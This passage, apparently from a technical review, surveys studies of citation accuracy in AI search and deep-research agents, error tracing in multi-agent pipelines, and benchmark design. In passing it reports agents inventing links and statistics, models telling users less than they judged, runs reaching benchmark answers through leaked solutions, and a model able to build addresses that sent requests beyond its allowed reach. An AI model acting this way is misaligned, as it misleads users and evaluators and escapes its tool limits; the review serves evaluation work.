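The downward trend in both models is more convincing than the first and last scores, so the exact size of the fall is doubtful. The paper doesn't report how many citations it used for each percentage, but 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and 80.0% could be four out of five. The high starting scores may be based on very few citations. GPT-5.4's last score also looks unusually low. It scored 47.7% in the main test, where the leading models averaged between 73 and 211 tool calls, and that is higher than any of its scores here with more than two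 calls.

Onweller and colleagues suggest that too much material makes a model mix up facts from different pages. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Longer research may also lead to longer reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. It may mean that more sentences rely on each link, or that the agent finds longer documents, which would lose more evidence when shortened. An experiment could separate these causes by asking for the same short report each time, with the same supporting pages, and changing only the amount of other material in the context.

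Even if the decline is real, it isn't a reason to stop searching early. GPT-5 answered more BrowseComp questions correctly when Lin and colleagues let it take more steps. An agent's answers can improve while its citations get worse. After a long run, a developer could have the agent check each claim in the finished report against the saved text of the cited pages. Requiring an exact supporting quote with each link, as WebGPT did, would make this quicker, because only the quote would have to be compared with the claim.

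### Eight measures of a cited answer

An answer can have other faults that a check of one citation at a time would miss. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to the public websites of several search and deep research products in August 2025. They split each answer into statements and downloaded the listed sources. They then filled in two grids, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it. The grids provide most of the eight measures:

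| Measure (data: Venkit and colleagues) | Definition | GPT-5 deep research | Perplexity deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Answers to debated questions that lack points for one side | 54.7% | 63.1% |
| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers in the most confident tone | 15.2% | 5.6% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question | 87.5% | 22.5% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | 0.0% | 57.5% |
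| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support all the supported statements | 87.5% | 5.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 79.1% | 58.0% |
| Citation thoroughness | Correct citations made, out of all the correct ones possible | 87.5% | 9.1% |

Citation accuracy is the same as citation precision. To see how it differs from the other measures, suppose an answer makes one statement each about Brackwater, Corvane and Glenport and lists three sources. A newspaper roundup supports all three statements, Brackwater's fare table supports the first, and Glenport's council minutes support the third. That makes five possible correct citations. The answer cites the fare table for both Brackwater and Corvane, and the minutes for Glenport. Two of its three citations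 are correct, so its accuracy is 2/3 and its thoroughness is 2/5. None of its statements counts as unsupported, because the roundup contains Corvane's fare. But the answer doesn't cite the roundup for any statement, so a reader who follows the Corvane link will find only Brackwater's fares.

Venkit and colleagues summarize citation accuracy as 40% to 80% across systems, but their detailed results range from 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79.1% for its deep research mode. The figures for unsupported statements look less trustworthy. In three of the seven set-ups in the deep research comparison, including GPT-5's deep research mode, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require this, so one of the two measures may contain an error.

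To measure one-sidedness, the researchers used 168 questions on debated subjects, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Most deep research modes gave one-sided answers to 55% to 95% of the questions. The exception was You.com's ARI mode, which gave none. Ordinary search modes gave one-sided answers to 49% to 90%. When the researchers reversed the wording of a question, GPT-5's deep research mode argued the opposite side.

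The measure is somewhat harsh, because a person who asks why something can't work has asked for reasons on one side. It also requires space for both sides of every debate, whatever the evidence. But a user who didn't notice the slant in the question could be misled even if every citation were accurate. To catch this, a tester has to ask the question both ways or look for evidence that the answer left out.

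### Audits of news answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries to check AI assistants' answers about news. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers by hand.

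They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini raised the sourcing figure considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%.

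Gemini often named a source without linking to it, and 42% of its answers had no direct link to any page. It also attributed information to broadcasters in ways the journalists found wrong or could not verify. For example, one answer on the Los Angeles fires credited several points to the Canadian broadcaster CBC but listed five sources, none from CBC. The test may have encouraged this, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

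Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all invented some links, including addresses on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that such links would make readers think it had quietly removed a story. In one answer about the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but cited only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to the site he had not, although the lack of coverage didn't support that claim.

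The graders worked for organizations that compete with AI assistants for readers, which could have made them stricter. But they also found that, on the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

The broadcasters hoped to repeat the audit regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but no newer round seems to have appeared. In July 2026, the EBU was still warning about AI-generated news, and coverage of the warning relied on the 2025 results (Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026)).

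In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC reports published the same day (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Four chatbots got more than 90% right. The best systems' scores fell by 11% to 13% when they had to answer without a list of options. More than 70% of errors came from failing to retrieve the right page, and a chatbot that did retrieve it almost always answered correctly.

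This suggests that chatbots can read a page well enough to extract a single fact. It doesn't contradict the low support rates in long reports, where a model has to keep track of many facts and their sources. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A Wikipedia page can be on the right subject but lack the detail needed to answer the question.

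In another recent test, Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots were inconsistent in how clearly they attributed claims to sources.

### Why the published rates differ

The rates in these studies range from a few percent to more than half, partly because they measure different things:

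| Study | What counts as a failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | A link that doesn't resolve and has no archived copy | 3–13% of links |
| Amani and colleagues | A claim that no cited or retrieved page supports | About 15–20% of claims |
| Onweller and colleagues | A cited page that doesn't support the sentence | 23–61% for leading models |
| Venkit and colleagues | A cited page that doesn't support the statement | 21–69% of citations |
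| EBU and BBC | A significant sourcing problem anywhere in the answer | 31% of answers |

The share of answers with at least one invented link is usually higher than the share of links that are invented. If 3% of links are invented, independently of one another, an answer with 20 links has a 46% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.97²⁰).

**Products and questions** also differ between studies. Onweller and colleagues built their own agent around each model, whereas Venkit and colleagues used companies' websites and the broadcasters used free versions. Results for one product may therefore not hold for another that uses the same model. The questions ranged from where Elon Musk was born, which one good page can answer, to requests for a long research report, which may need dozens.

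**Definitions** can change the support rate for the same report. Suppose a report has 100 citations. Ten link to pages that won't open, 54 fully support their claims, 18 support part of the claim and 18 don't support it at all. The support rate is 54% if the tester counts every citation and accepts only full support. It is 60% if the tester leaves out the pages that won't open, and 80% if the tester also accepts partial support.

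Some tests also give credit for citations elsewhere in a report. In *Thomson* (2026), a claim without support in its own paragraph passes if it follows from a claim that the judge has already verified in another paragraph. This is reasonable for a report that cites Brackwater's fare once and repeats it in the conclusion. This rule gives a higher score than one that requires a citation every time.

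Many sites block automated checkers. Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of their sources and left them out of the calculations that depend on a page's content. *Thomson* also leaves out pages that its checker can't retrieve. Excluding unreadable pages avoids blaming the agent for a paywall, but it can hide invented links, so testers should report the number of unreadable pages separately.

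**Judges** also make mistakes. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight model judges had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75 when deciding whether pages supported claims. F1 penalizes both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected citations, and a perfect judge scores 1. These errors can skew the published support rate. If pages support 80% of claims, and the judge rejects 15% of the supported claims and accepts 10% of the unsupported ones, the published rate will be 70% (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10).

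Most of these rates also describe models that companies have since replaced with better ones. The news audit and *DeepTRACE* date from mid-2025, and Rao and colleagues' figures for invented links come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such delays are normal. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 studies of generative AI and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. Today's agents may invent fewer links and support more of their claims.

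However, more capable models don't necessarily describe their sources more accurately. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested models on research questions that nobody had studied before the models' training ended. GPT-6-Astra classified 98% of them as unstudied when asked directly, but only about 8% of its answers to the questions plainly said so. The six leading systems also tended to overstate how closely the papers they cited addressed the question. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question had been studied, but had a larger gap between those judgments and what they told the user.

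## Finding which agent introduced an error

A citation check on the finished report can show that a link doesn't support a sentence, but not which agent introduced the error. Suppose the subagent researching Glenport reads council minutes that record the fare rise but give no starting month. It reports that the fare rose "in September" and links to the minutes, and the orchestrator copies the sentence and link into the report. Changing the orchestrator's instructions wouldn't help, because it passed on exactly what it received. But the finished sentence would look the same if the subagent had left the month out and the orchestrator had added it. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to compare each agent's output with the material that agent received.

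In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors to individual agents in three open deep research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these were the top three open systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of requests for long reports. In each system, a search component returns snippets or summaries of pages, subagents called researchers turn these into notes, and an orchestrator produces the final report.

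### Testing one agent

The test takes one sentence that an agent wrote, along with everything the agent received. It assumes that the input is correct, so an agent doesn't get the blame for errors it inherited. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, then works through three checks:

1. **Does the input support the sentence?** The judge copies out every supporting passage. A program confirms that the passages appear word for word in the input, and the judge checks that together they support the whole sentence.
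2. **Do those passages have citations?** The judge sets aside any passage without one and checks whether the rest still support the sentence.
3. **Does the sentence carry the citations on?** The judge keeps only the passages whose citations all accompany the sentence, and checks for support once more.

The first check that fails determines the type of error:

| Error | Definition | Example from an orchestrator |
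|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The input doesn't fully support the sentence | The note gives Glenport's fares, and the orchestrator adds a month |
| Reliance on uncited input | The sentence depends on a passage that has no citation | The note gives the fares without a link, and the orchestrator repeats them |
| Uncited output | Cited passages support the sentence, but it has no citation | The note links to the minutes, and the orchestrator drops the link |
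| Insufficient citations | The sentence has a citation but lacks others that it needs | The old and new fares come from different pages, and the orchestrator links to only one |

A hallucination in this sense can be true. One AI-Q report made claims about Japanese consumers that the orchestrator's input did not support, although the cited page discussed some of them. The claims may have come from the model's training data.

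The test is simpler for snippets copied directly from a page. The judge checks whether the full page supports the snippet, because taking a passage out of context can change its meaning.

### Following a sentence back

To trace errors in a final report, the method first finds sentences that need a citation but aren't supported by the pages they cite. It uses the page text saved during the run and ignores links to pages the system never retrieved. It then tests each of these sentences against the orchestrator's input. If the orchestrator didn't make an error, the method finds the agent that wrote the supporting passages and tests that agent in the same way, continuing until it finds an error or reaches an original page.

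One AI-Q report stated that the US Space Force planned to put data from tracking objects near the Moon into shared databases. The report cited real news articles, but they didn't mention such a plan. The search went through three agents:

- **The orchestrator passed.** A researcher's note described the plan and cited the articles, and the orchestrator kept those citations.
- **The researcher passed.** It had taken the plan from an answer written by AI-Q's search service, and it attached the links that came with that answer.
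- **The search service failed.** Its answer was supposed to summarize the retrieved pages, but none of them contained the plan. The error was a hallucination.

Two agents handled the claim correctly under the test's rules, but each made it look better sourced than it was. A developer could prevent this error by checking the search service's answers or leaving them out.

### Results for three systems

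On 20 English questions, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues also sampled up to ten sentences from each agent for each question, whether or not those sentences affected the final report.

| Agent (data: Hirsch and colleagues) | Sampled items with an error | Share of final-report errors that began there |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q: search snippets | 3.8% | 0% |
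| AI-Q: search service's answers | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q: researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q: orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent: page summaries | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent: researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent: reporter, which drafts the report | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent: orchestrator, which edits the draft | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit: page summaries | 14.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit: researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
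| TrajectoryKit: orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's researcher made errors more than twice as often as its orchestrator, but most errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. This is possible because the first column covers everything an agent writes, including notes that nobody uses, while the second covers only errors that reach the reader. The orchestrator writes the whole report, so a researcher's error counts in the second column only if the orchestrator repeats it accurately.

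Of every 100 final sentences that need a citation, about 41 fail, and the orchestrator accounts for about 35 of those failures (84.7%). That is close to its own error rate of 30.9%. The researcher accounts for only about six, perhaps because AI-Q also gives the orchestrator the original snippets, so it doesn't have to rely on the notes.

The direction of the search also raises the orchestrator's share. Suppose the researcher invents Glenport's starting month and the orchestrator then drops the link. The search records an uncited output by the orchestrator and never examines the researcher. Restoring the link would fix the recorded error but leave the invented month in place. So we can't conclude that a perfect orchestrator would remove 84.7% of AI-Q's errors.

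Citation errors and hallucinations may need different repairs. Among the final-report errors that began with the orchestrator, about 70% in AI-Q and 99% in MS-Agent were citation errors. MS-Agent sometimes cited the code number of an internal note, which a reader can't open. Because each note stores its sources, a program could replace the code with the addresses of those sources. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of final-report errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality, so that score didn't reveal the hallucinations.

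TrajectoryKit uses one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every agent, while the other two systems use much stronger models as orchestrators (GPT-5.2 in AI-Q and GPT-5 in MS-Agent). This probably explains much of the difference in hallucinations, but the researchers did not swap models within a system to test it. The low error rates for page summaries suggest that summarizing one page at a time is safer than combining several.

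### Repairing the hand-off

Hirsch and colleagues used these results to choose two repairs for AI-Q. In one version, they removed the researchers' notes and gave the orchestrator only the snippets from the pages that the notes cited. In the other, they kept the notes and added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without citations. They tested each version on 50 questions:

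| Version of AI-Q (data: Hirsch and colleagues) | Citation recall (± standard error) | Citation precision (± standard error) | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 |

The gains in recall are uncertain. If the versions' results were independent, the standard error of the difference between the original and the snippet version would be √(3.9² + 4.1²) ≈ 5.7 points, slightly more than the gain of 5.2. All the versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. The original system's recall also differed by almost 6 points between the 20 questions used for tracing and the full set of 50. The snippet version's gain in precision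 is somewhat more convincing, at about 1.8 standard errors.

With the added instruction, uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all types fell only from 70% to 60%. The other two types of citation error together must therefore have grown from about 22% to 47%. The orchestrator may often have added a link but not every link the sentence needed.

Both repairs are still worth trying, because they are simple and barely changed the quality score. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a stricter hand-off, in which the agent that reads a page must attach an exact quote to each finding. A separate verifier then corrects or rejects any finding that the quote doesn't support. In the Glenport example, the quote from the minutes would contain no month, so the verifier could catch the error before it reached the orchestrator.

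### How far to trust a trace

To check the method, pairs of graduate students labeled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third person settled disagreements. The students agreed substantially with each other (kappa 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). The method's label matched the final label 76% of the time (kappa 0.62). It also found the same supporting passages as the students for 75% of the relevant sentences.

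With only 50 sentences, the true rate of matching labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 88%. A long trace is less reliable than a single test because it needs several correct judgments. If each judgment is independent and right 76% of the time, all three in a trace like the Space Force one would be right only 44% of the time. A developer should therefore look for patterns across many traces and check individual cases by hand before acting on them. The method also skips tables, so if an answer to the bus question listed the fares in a table, the method would miss any errors there.

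### Other ways to assign blame

Other researchers give a model the log of a whole failed run and ask which step caused the failure, which is harder than testing one sentence against one agent's input. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on this task using Who&When, a public set of failed multi-agent runs. On the longer runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time, but no model found the right step more than 39% of the time. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 of these longer runs.

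Results for deep research agents are no better. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 runs and had experts mark the harmful errors. On a test set of 1,000 runs, their best method correctly located the first error 24.1% of the time. The method lists the agent's claims, checks the evidence for each one and traces which later steps relied on it. They also found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended with a correct answer, so checking only failed runs would miss many faulty steps.

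Studies of whole runs tend to find that errors begin early, whereas Hirsch and colleagues found that most began with the last agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed multi-agent runs. In the 88 that came from Who&When, the first error typically came 18% of the way through. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that in Gemini's and OpenAI's deep research products, more than 57% of the errors that led to later errors came in the first third of the run. These studies looked for the origins of false claims and bad plans, while Hirsch and colleagues also counted lost citations, which often happen during the final write-up.

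The rule for assigning blame matters too. Suppose a subagent invents a fare, a verifier approves it, and the orchestrator reports it without the subagent's link. Three methods would blame three different agents:

| Method | Rule | Agent blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu* | The earliest step whose correction would have made the answer right | The subagent |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | The step where an agent responsible for catching the error missed it | The verifier |
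| Hirsch and colleagues | The first error found when searching back from the report | The orchestrator |

All three agents need fixing. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that research on assigning blame generally assumes a single decisive error, although small errors can add up. A developer could adapt Hirsch and colleagues' method by continuing the search after the first error and recording every error on the way back to the original page.

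Early errors survive partly because other agents rarely challenge them. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. A language model labeled these runs and no human checked its labels, so the counts are approximate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations, and found no case in which an agent fetched a source again to check another agent's factual claim.

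### What the logs must contain

Tracing requires more than a list of searches and final answers. A developer needs to save:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Everything each agent received, including its instructions | Testing the agent against its input |
| Everything each agent wrote, including drafts and edits | Finding where a claim first appeared |
| The address and full text of each retrieved page | Checking claims and spotting links to pages the system never opened |
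| The passage behind each claim | Following a sentence back without having to search for its source |
| Failed requests and crashes | Separating agents' errors from faults in the surrounding software |

The agents' inputs are especially important for tracing an error. When Chen, Wang and colleagues gave an attribution agent full logs of 220 failed runs, it found the right step 30% of the time, compared with 19% without the agents' inputs. Missing pages also limit what a developer can test. Hirsch and colleagues could not check TrajectoryKit's search snippets because they did not have the original pages.

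Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that ordinary logs record what an agent did but not which evidence supports each claim. They propose storing links between each claim and the evidence for and against it while the agent works. This would make errors easier to trace, though a model could still record the wrong passage.

The list of retrieved pages can also reveal second-hand citations. In a small audit, *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) classified 20 of 33 citations as relayed, meaning the system had read about the cited source on another page but had not retrieved the source itself. A reviewer checked 15 of those sources and found that only two fully supported the claims they were cited for.

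Crash records can prevent a developer from blaming the wrong agent. In 26 of the 58 longer runs in the full Who&When set, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 21 of those 25 runs, the human labelers had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator.

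Outside testers often can't get all these records. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct runs of commercial products from what the companies' websites displayed. Grok's site didn't show the planning steps, so they could not test whether its errors began in planning.

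## Testing and grading a web-search agent

Tracing shows where individual errors come from, but a developer also needs to know how often an agent goes wrong. Measuring this requires a set of questions, pages to search and a way to grade the answers. Changing any one of these can move an agent's score by more than the gap between the leading models.

### Questions with an answer key

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers, so a grader only has to compare the agent's answer with a key. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Anthropic's July report on Claude Opus 5, and Steel.dev, a public leaderboard that mostly collects companies' own figures.

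| Model (data: OpenAI, Anthropic, Steel.dev) | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 93.6% (ten agents) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% (four agents) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% |

BrowseComp scores barely separate the leading models any more. With 1,266 questions, a score of 91% has a standard error of √(0.91 × 0.09 / 1,266) ≈ 0.8 percentage points, and the top four single agents are within 1.1 points of each other. AREX-2, an open model with just 27 billion parameters, reaches 84.0%.

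The software around a model can make a larger difference. Steel.dev lists the open model Qwen3.5-397B at 78.6% when the software discards old material from the model's context and 69.0% when it condenses that material instead. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, tested four models with four search providers and several limits on searching. Its best result was 89.0% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 91.3%), for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search. A score therefore describes a model together with its search tool, search limits and way of managing context.

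BrowseComp measures how well an agent can find an obscure fact. It gives full marks for a right answer even if the link is invented, and it has no questions for which the best response is to decline. It also doesn't test whether an agent can compile a complete list, as the bus question requires.

DeepSearchQA does test this, with 900 prompts from 17 fields that each ask for an exhaustive list. Its main score, F1, combines the share of listed items that are right (precision) with the share of right items that are listed (recall):

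F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent correctly lists Brackwater, Corvane and Glenport but wrongly adds Dunmere. Its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.86. An agent that lists all eight cities still scores 0.55. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an F1 of 91.3% with a single agent and 92.5% with subagents. Because F1 gives credit for partly correct lists, the share of lists with no mistakes could be much lower.

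### Reports without an answer key

An answer key can't list every acceptable version of a long report, so graders use criteria instead. *LiveResearchBench* (2025), by Wang, Ming and colleagues, contains 100 research tasks that took more than 1,500 hours of human labor to create. The tasks are based on interviews and a survey of what people would ask a deep research agent. They state the scope, the intended reader and the format wherever these matter. Many require information up to the present, and the tester fills in the date of the test.

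DeepResearch Bench is another set of 100 tasks, which according to Wang and colleagues often don't specify the intended reader, format or scope. The same agent may therefore interpret a task differently from one run to the next, and a tester could wrongly blame the agent for inconsistency that the vague task caused.

*LiveResearchBench* grades presentation, consistency, coverage, depth of analysis, whether claims have citations, and whether those citations are accurate. It needs several grades because a report can do well on one and badly on another. For example, one item on the coverage checklist is whether a report gives the size of a market in 2024 and 2025, so a report with two wrong figures would pass that item. When Wang and colleagues tested 17 systems, they found that most could collect information but struggled to produce an insightful analysis.

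DRACO has 100 tasks drawn from real users' requests, with expert-written criteria for factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations. Perplexity chose the tasks and criteria, and it also sells a deep research product that competes on the test. The test can still be valid, but a buyer should also look at results on questions that no seller chose.

DRACO scores are hard to compare across companies. The original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade Claude models' reports, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The card reports that changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of systems stays the same. A company that uses its own model as the judge may also benefit from self-preference, the tendency of models to favor their own output.

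For a product that writes reports, a developer needs both kinds of test, since accuracy on short questions doesn't guarantee well-supported reports.

### Pages that change and answers that leak

An answer key can go out of date. If Hallin raises its fare next week, a key that lists three cities will mark a correct answer wrong. Questions can also become easier over time. The bus question takes many searches today, but after a newspaper publishes a table of all the fare changes, it will take one.

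A more serious problem is that people discuss benchmark questions online, and an agent with a search tool can find the answers. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for two models after an improved check found runs that had reached the answer in unintended ways:

| Set-up (data: Anthropic for Opus 4.6, Anthropic for Sonnet 4.6) | Unintended solutions found by the improved check | Score before | Score after |
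|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with subagents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with subagents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

For both models, the check flagged more answers from the multi-agent set-up than from the single-agent one. This makes sense because several agents open more pages and have more chances to come across a leak. But the single-agent counts include only cases that an earlier check had missed, while the multi-agent counts may include all cases, so the table is weak evidence of how much more contamination there was in the multi-agent set-ups.

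Anthropic also corrected the single-agent and multi-agent scores differently. It marked the single agents' flagged answers wrong, but reran the multi-agent set-ups' flagged questions with the leaks blocked. In the reruns, Opus 4.6 again solved 8 of its 11 questions, and Sonnet 4.6 solved 5 of 11. If the single agents had solved their flagged questions at the same rates, their scores would have been about 0.2 and 0.3 points higher. These increases are too small to explain the multi-agent advantage of about 3 points for Opus and 8 for Sonnet.

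These corrections cover only the leaks that the checks caught. For another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the questions and has a model review every run afterward. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also limited the page-opening tool to addresses that had appeared in the conversation, because it had found that a model could otherwise build addresses that ran the model's code on outside services and sent requests anywhere on the web.

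A model can also know an answer from training. As a simple control, testers can run the same questions with search switched off to see how much searching adds. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions and found that, on the hardest ones, blocking all tools barely changed one model's score. That model had mostly stopped using its tools on those questions, so its score was a poor measure of how well it could search.

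### Fixed collections, fresh questions and invented worlds

Testers have three main ways to control what an agent can find:

| Pages to search | What this prevents | What it leaves out or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed collection, as in BrowseComp-Plus | Pages changing between tests, and new leaks | Answers that models remember, and live problems such as blocked sites |
| The live web, with fresh questions | Remembered and leaked answers, for a while | Scores from different months come from different questions |
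| An invented world | Remembered answers, leaks and changes | Real search rankings, and most kinds of misleading page |

A fixed collection is best for comparing two versions of an agent, because both search the same pages. Fresh questions are better for a final check before release. *LiveBrowseComp*, whose questions cover the previous 90 days, showed how much lower scores can be when a model has no memory of the answer. But fresh questions soon become outdated, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

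In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the third approach. They paired real names, such as two camera brands or two soccer players, and had a model write questions about an imagined future. A second model listed the facts of that future and worked out from them the one answer to each question. An automatic check removed 392 of the 2,000 questions for contradictions, implausible facts or inconsistent answers, leaving 1,608. Nobody could have learned the answers in advance, because the events are fictional.

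A third model simulated the search engine. It received the agent's query and the list of facts, then wrote four short news results. If the query was for a single fact on the list, at least one result included that fact. If the query was for several things at once, all four results were vague commentary. For example, in a version of this world about bus fares, "Glenport single fare 2031" would return the fare, while "which cities raised bus fares in 2031" would return nothing useful.

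To find where models went wrong, Chen and colleagues tested them in three ways. Some trials supplied every fact and allowed no searching. Others required the model to search but included advice on writing narrow queries. The hardest trials gave only the question and basic instructions for the search tool.

| Model (data: Chen and colleagues) | Correct with all facts supplied | Correct with search and advice | Correct with search alone | Share of facts found with search alone |
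|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 33.2% | 19.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.5% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 67.2% | 34.3% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 12.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4% | 19.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |

Qwen3-32B was the best model when it was given all the facts, but it made only about two searches per question when it had to find them itself. The advice raised the five open models' scores by 6 to 12 points, but they remained far below their scores with all the facts. Most of the gap therefore came from failing to collect the evidence, and only a small part from not knowing what kind of query would work.

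Longer searches brought diminishing returns. In GPT-5's longer runs, about 32% of first queries found a fact, but the running average fell to 22–24% in later steps. The agents evidently didn't learn from their successful queries that narrow queries worked better. Many also answered before they had found enough facts, even on the hardest questions, which needed at least 11 facts.

These scores are weak evidence of accuracy on the real web. A live search engine often gives a useful result for a broad query, while this one was designed to withhold the facts. Agents could not open pages, and one Qwen model both wrote the search results and graded the answers. Some answers were also easy to guess. Youtu Agent 7B, which hardly ever searched when it had the advice, still got 4% right.

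The three-part design is worth copying even for ordinary questions. A developer could give an agent the fare tables for all eight cities and ask the bus question, then ask it again with only web search. If the agent lists Dunmere both times, better searching won't fix the error.

### How a model judge scores a report

A person can check a short answer in seconds, but a report may contain a hundred claims, so most tests use a model judge. Onweller and colleagues paired claims with links using a program that relies on the report's formatting and needs no model. For each pair, the judge returns 1 if the linked page supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The support rate is the average of these scores.

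*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way to approximate a function, is "a finite sum of terms". The claim links to a calculus textbook that describes the series as an infinite sum. The page is relevant but contradicts the claim, so the judge should give 1 for relevance and 0 for support.

**Missing text** can make a judge reject a good citation, for example when a program cuts pages short. It can also make a complete report score as empty. This happened in earlier Anthropic tests because models sometimes left out the tags that were supposed to mark their final report. Anthropic now has the model save its report as a file.

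**Vague criteria** cause disagreements between judges. In the study with the Taylor series example, judges were asked whether a page was relevant, but also whether it provided "supporting information". So when a page was on the right subject but contradicted the claim, some judges passed it and others failed it. This was the most common source of disagreement about relevance.

A judge can be biased even when its overall score looks good. The study tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations from one long report, with errors deliberately added to about 60% of the claims. Six models proposed the correct labels, and a person reviewed them all and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. The last row below is calculated for an imaginary judge that accepts every citation.

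| Judge (data: *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*) | Relevance: F1 | Relevance: kappa | Support: F1 | Support: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
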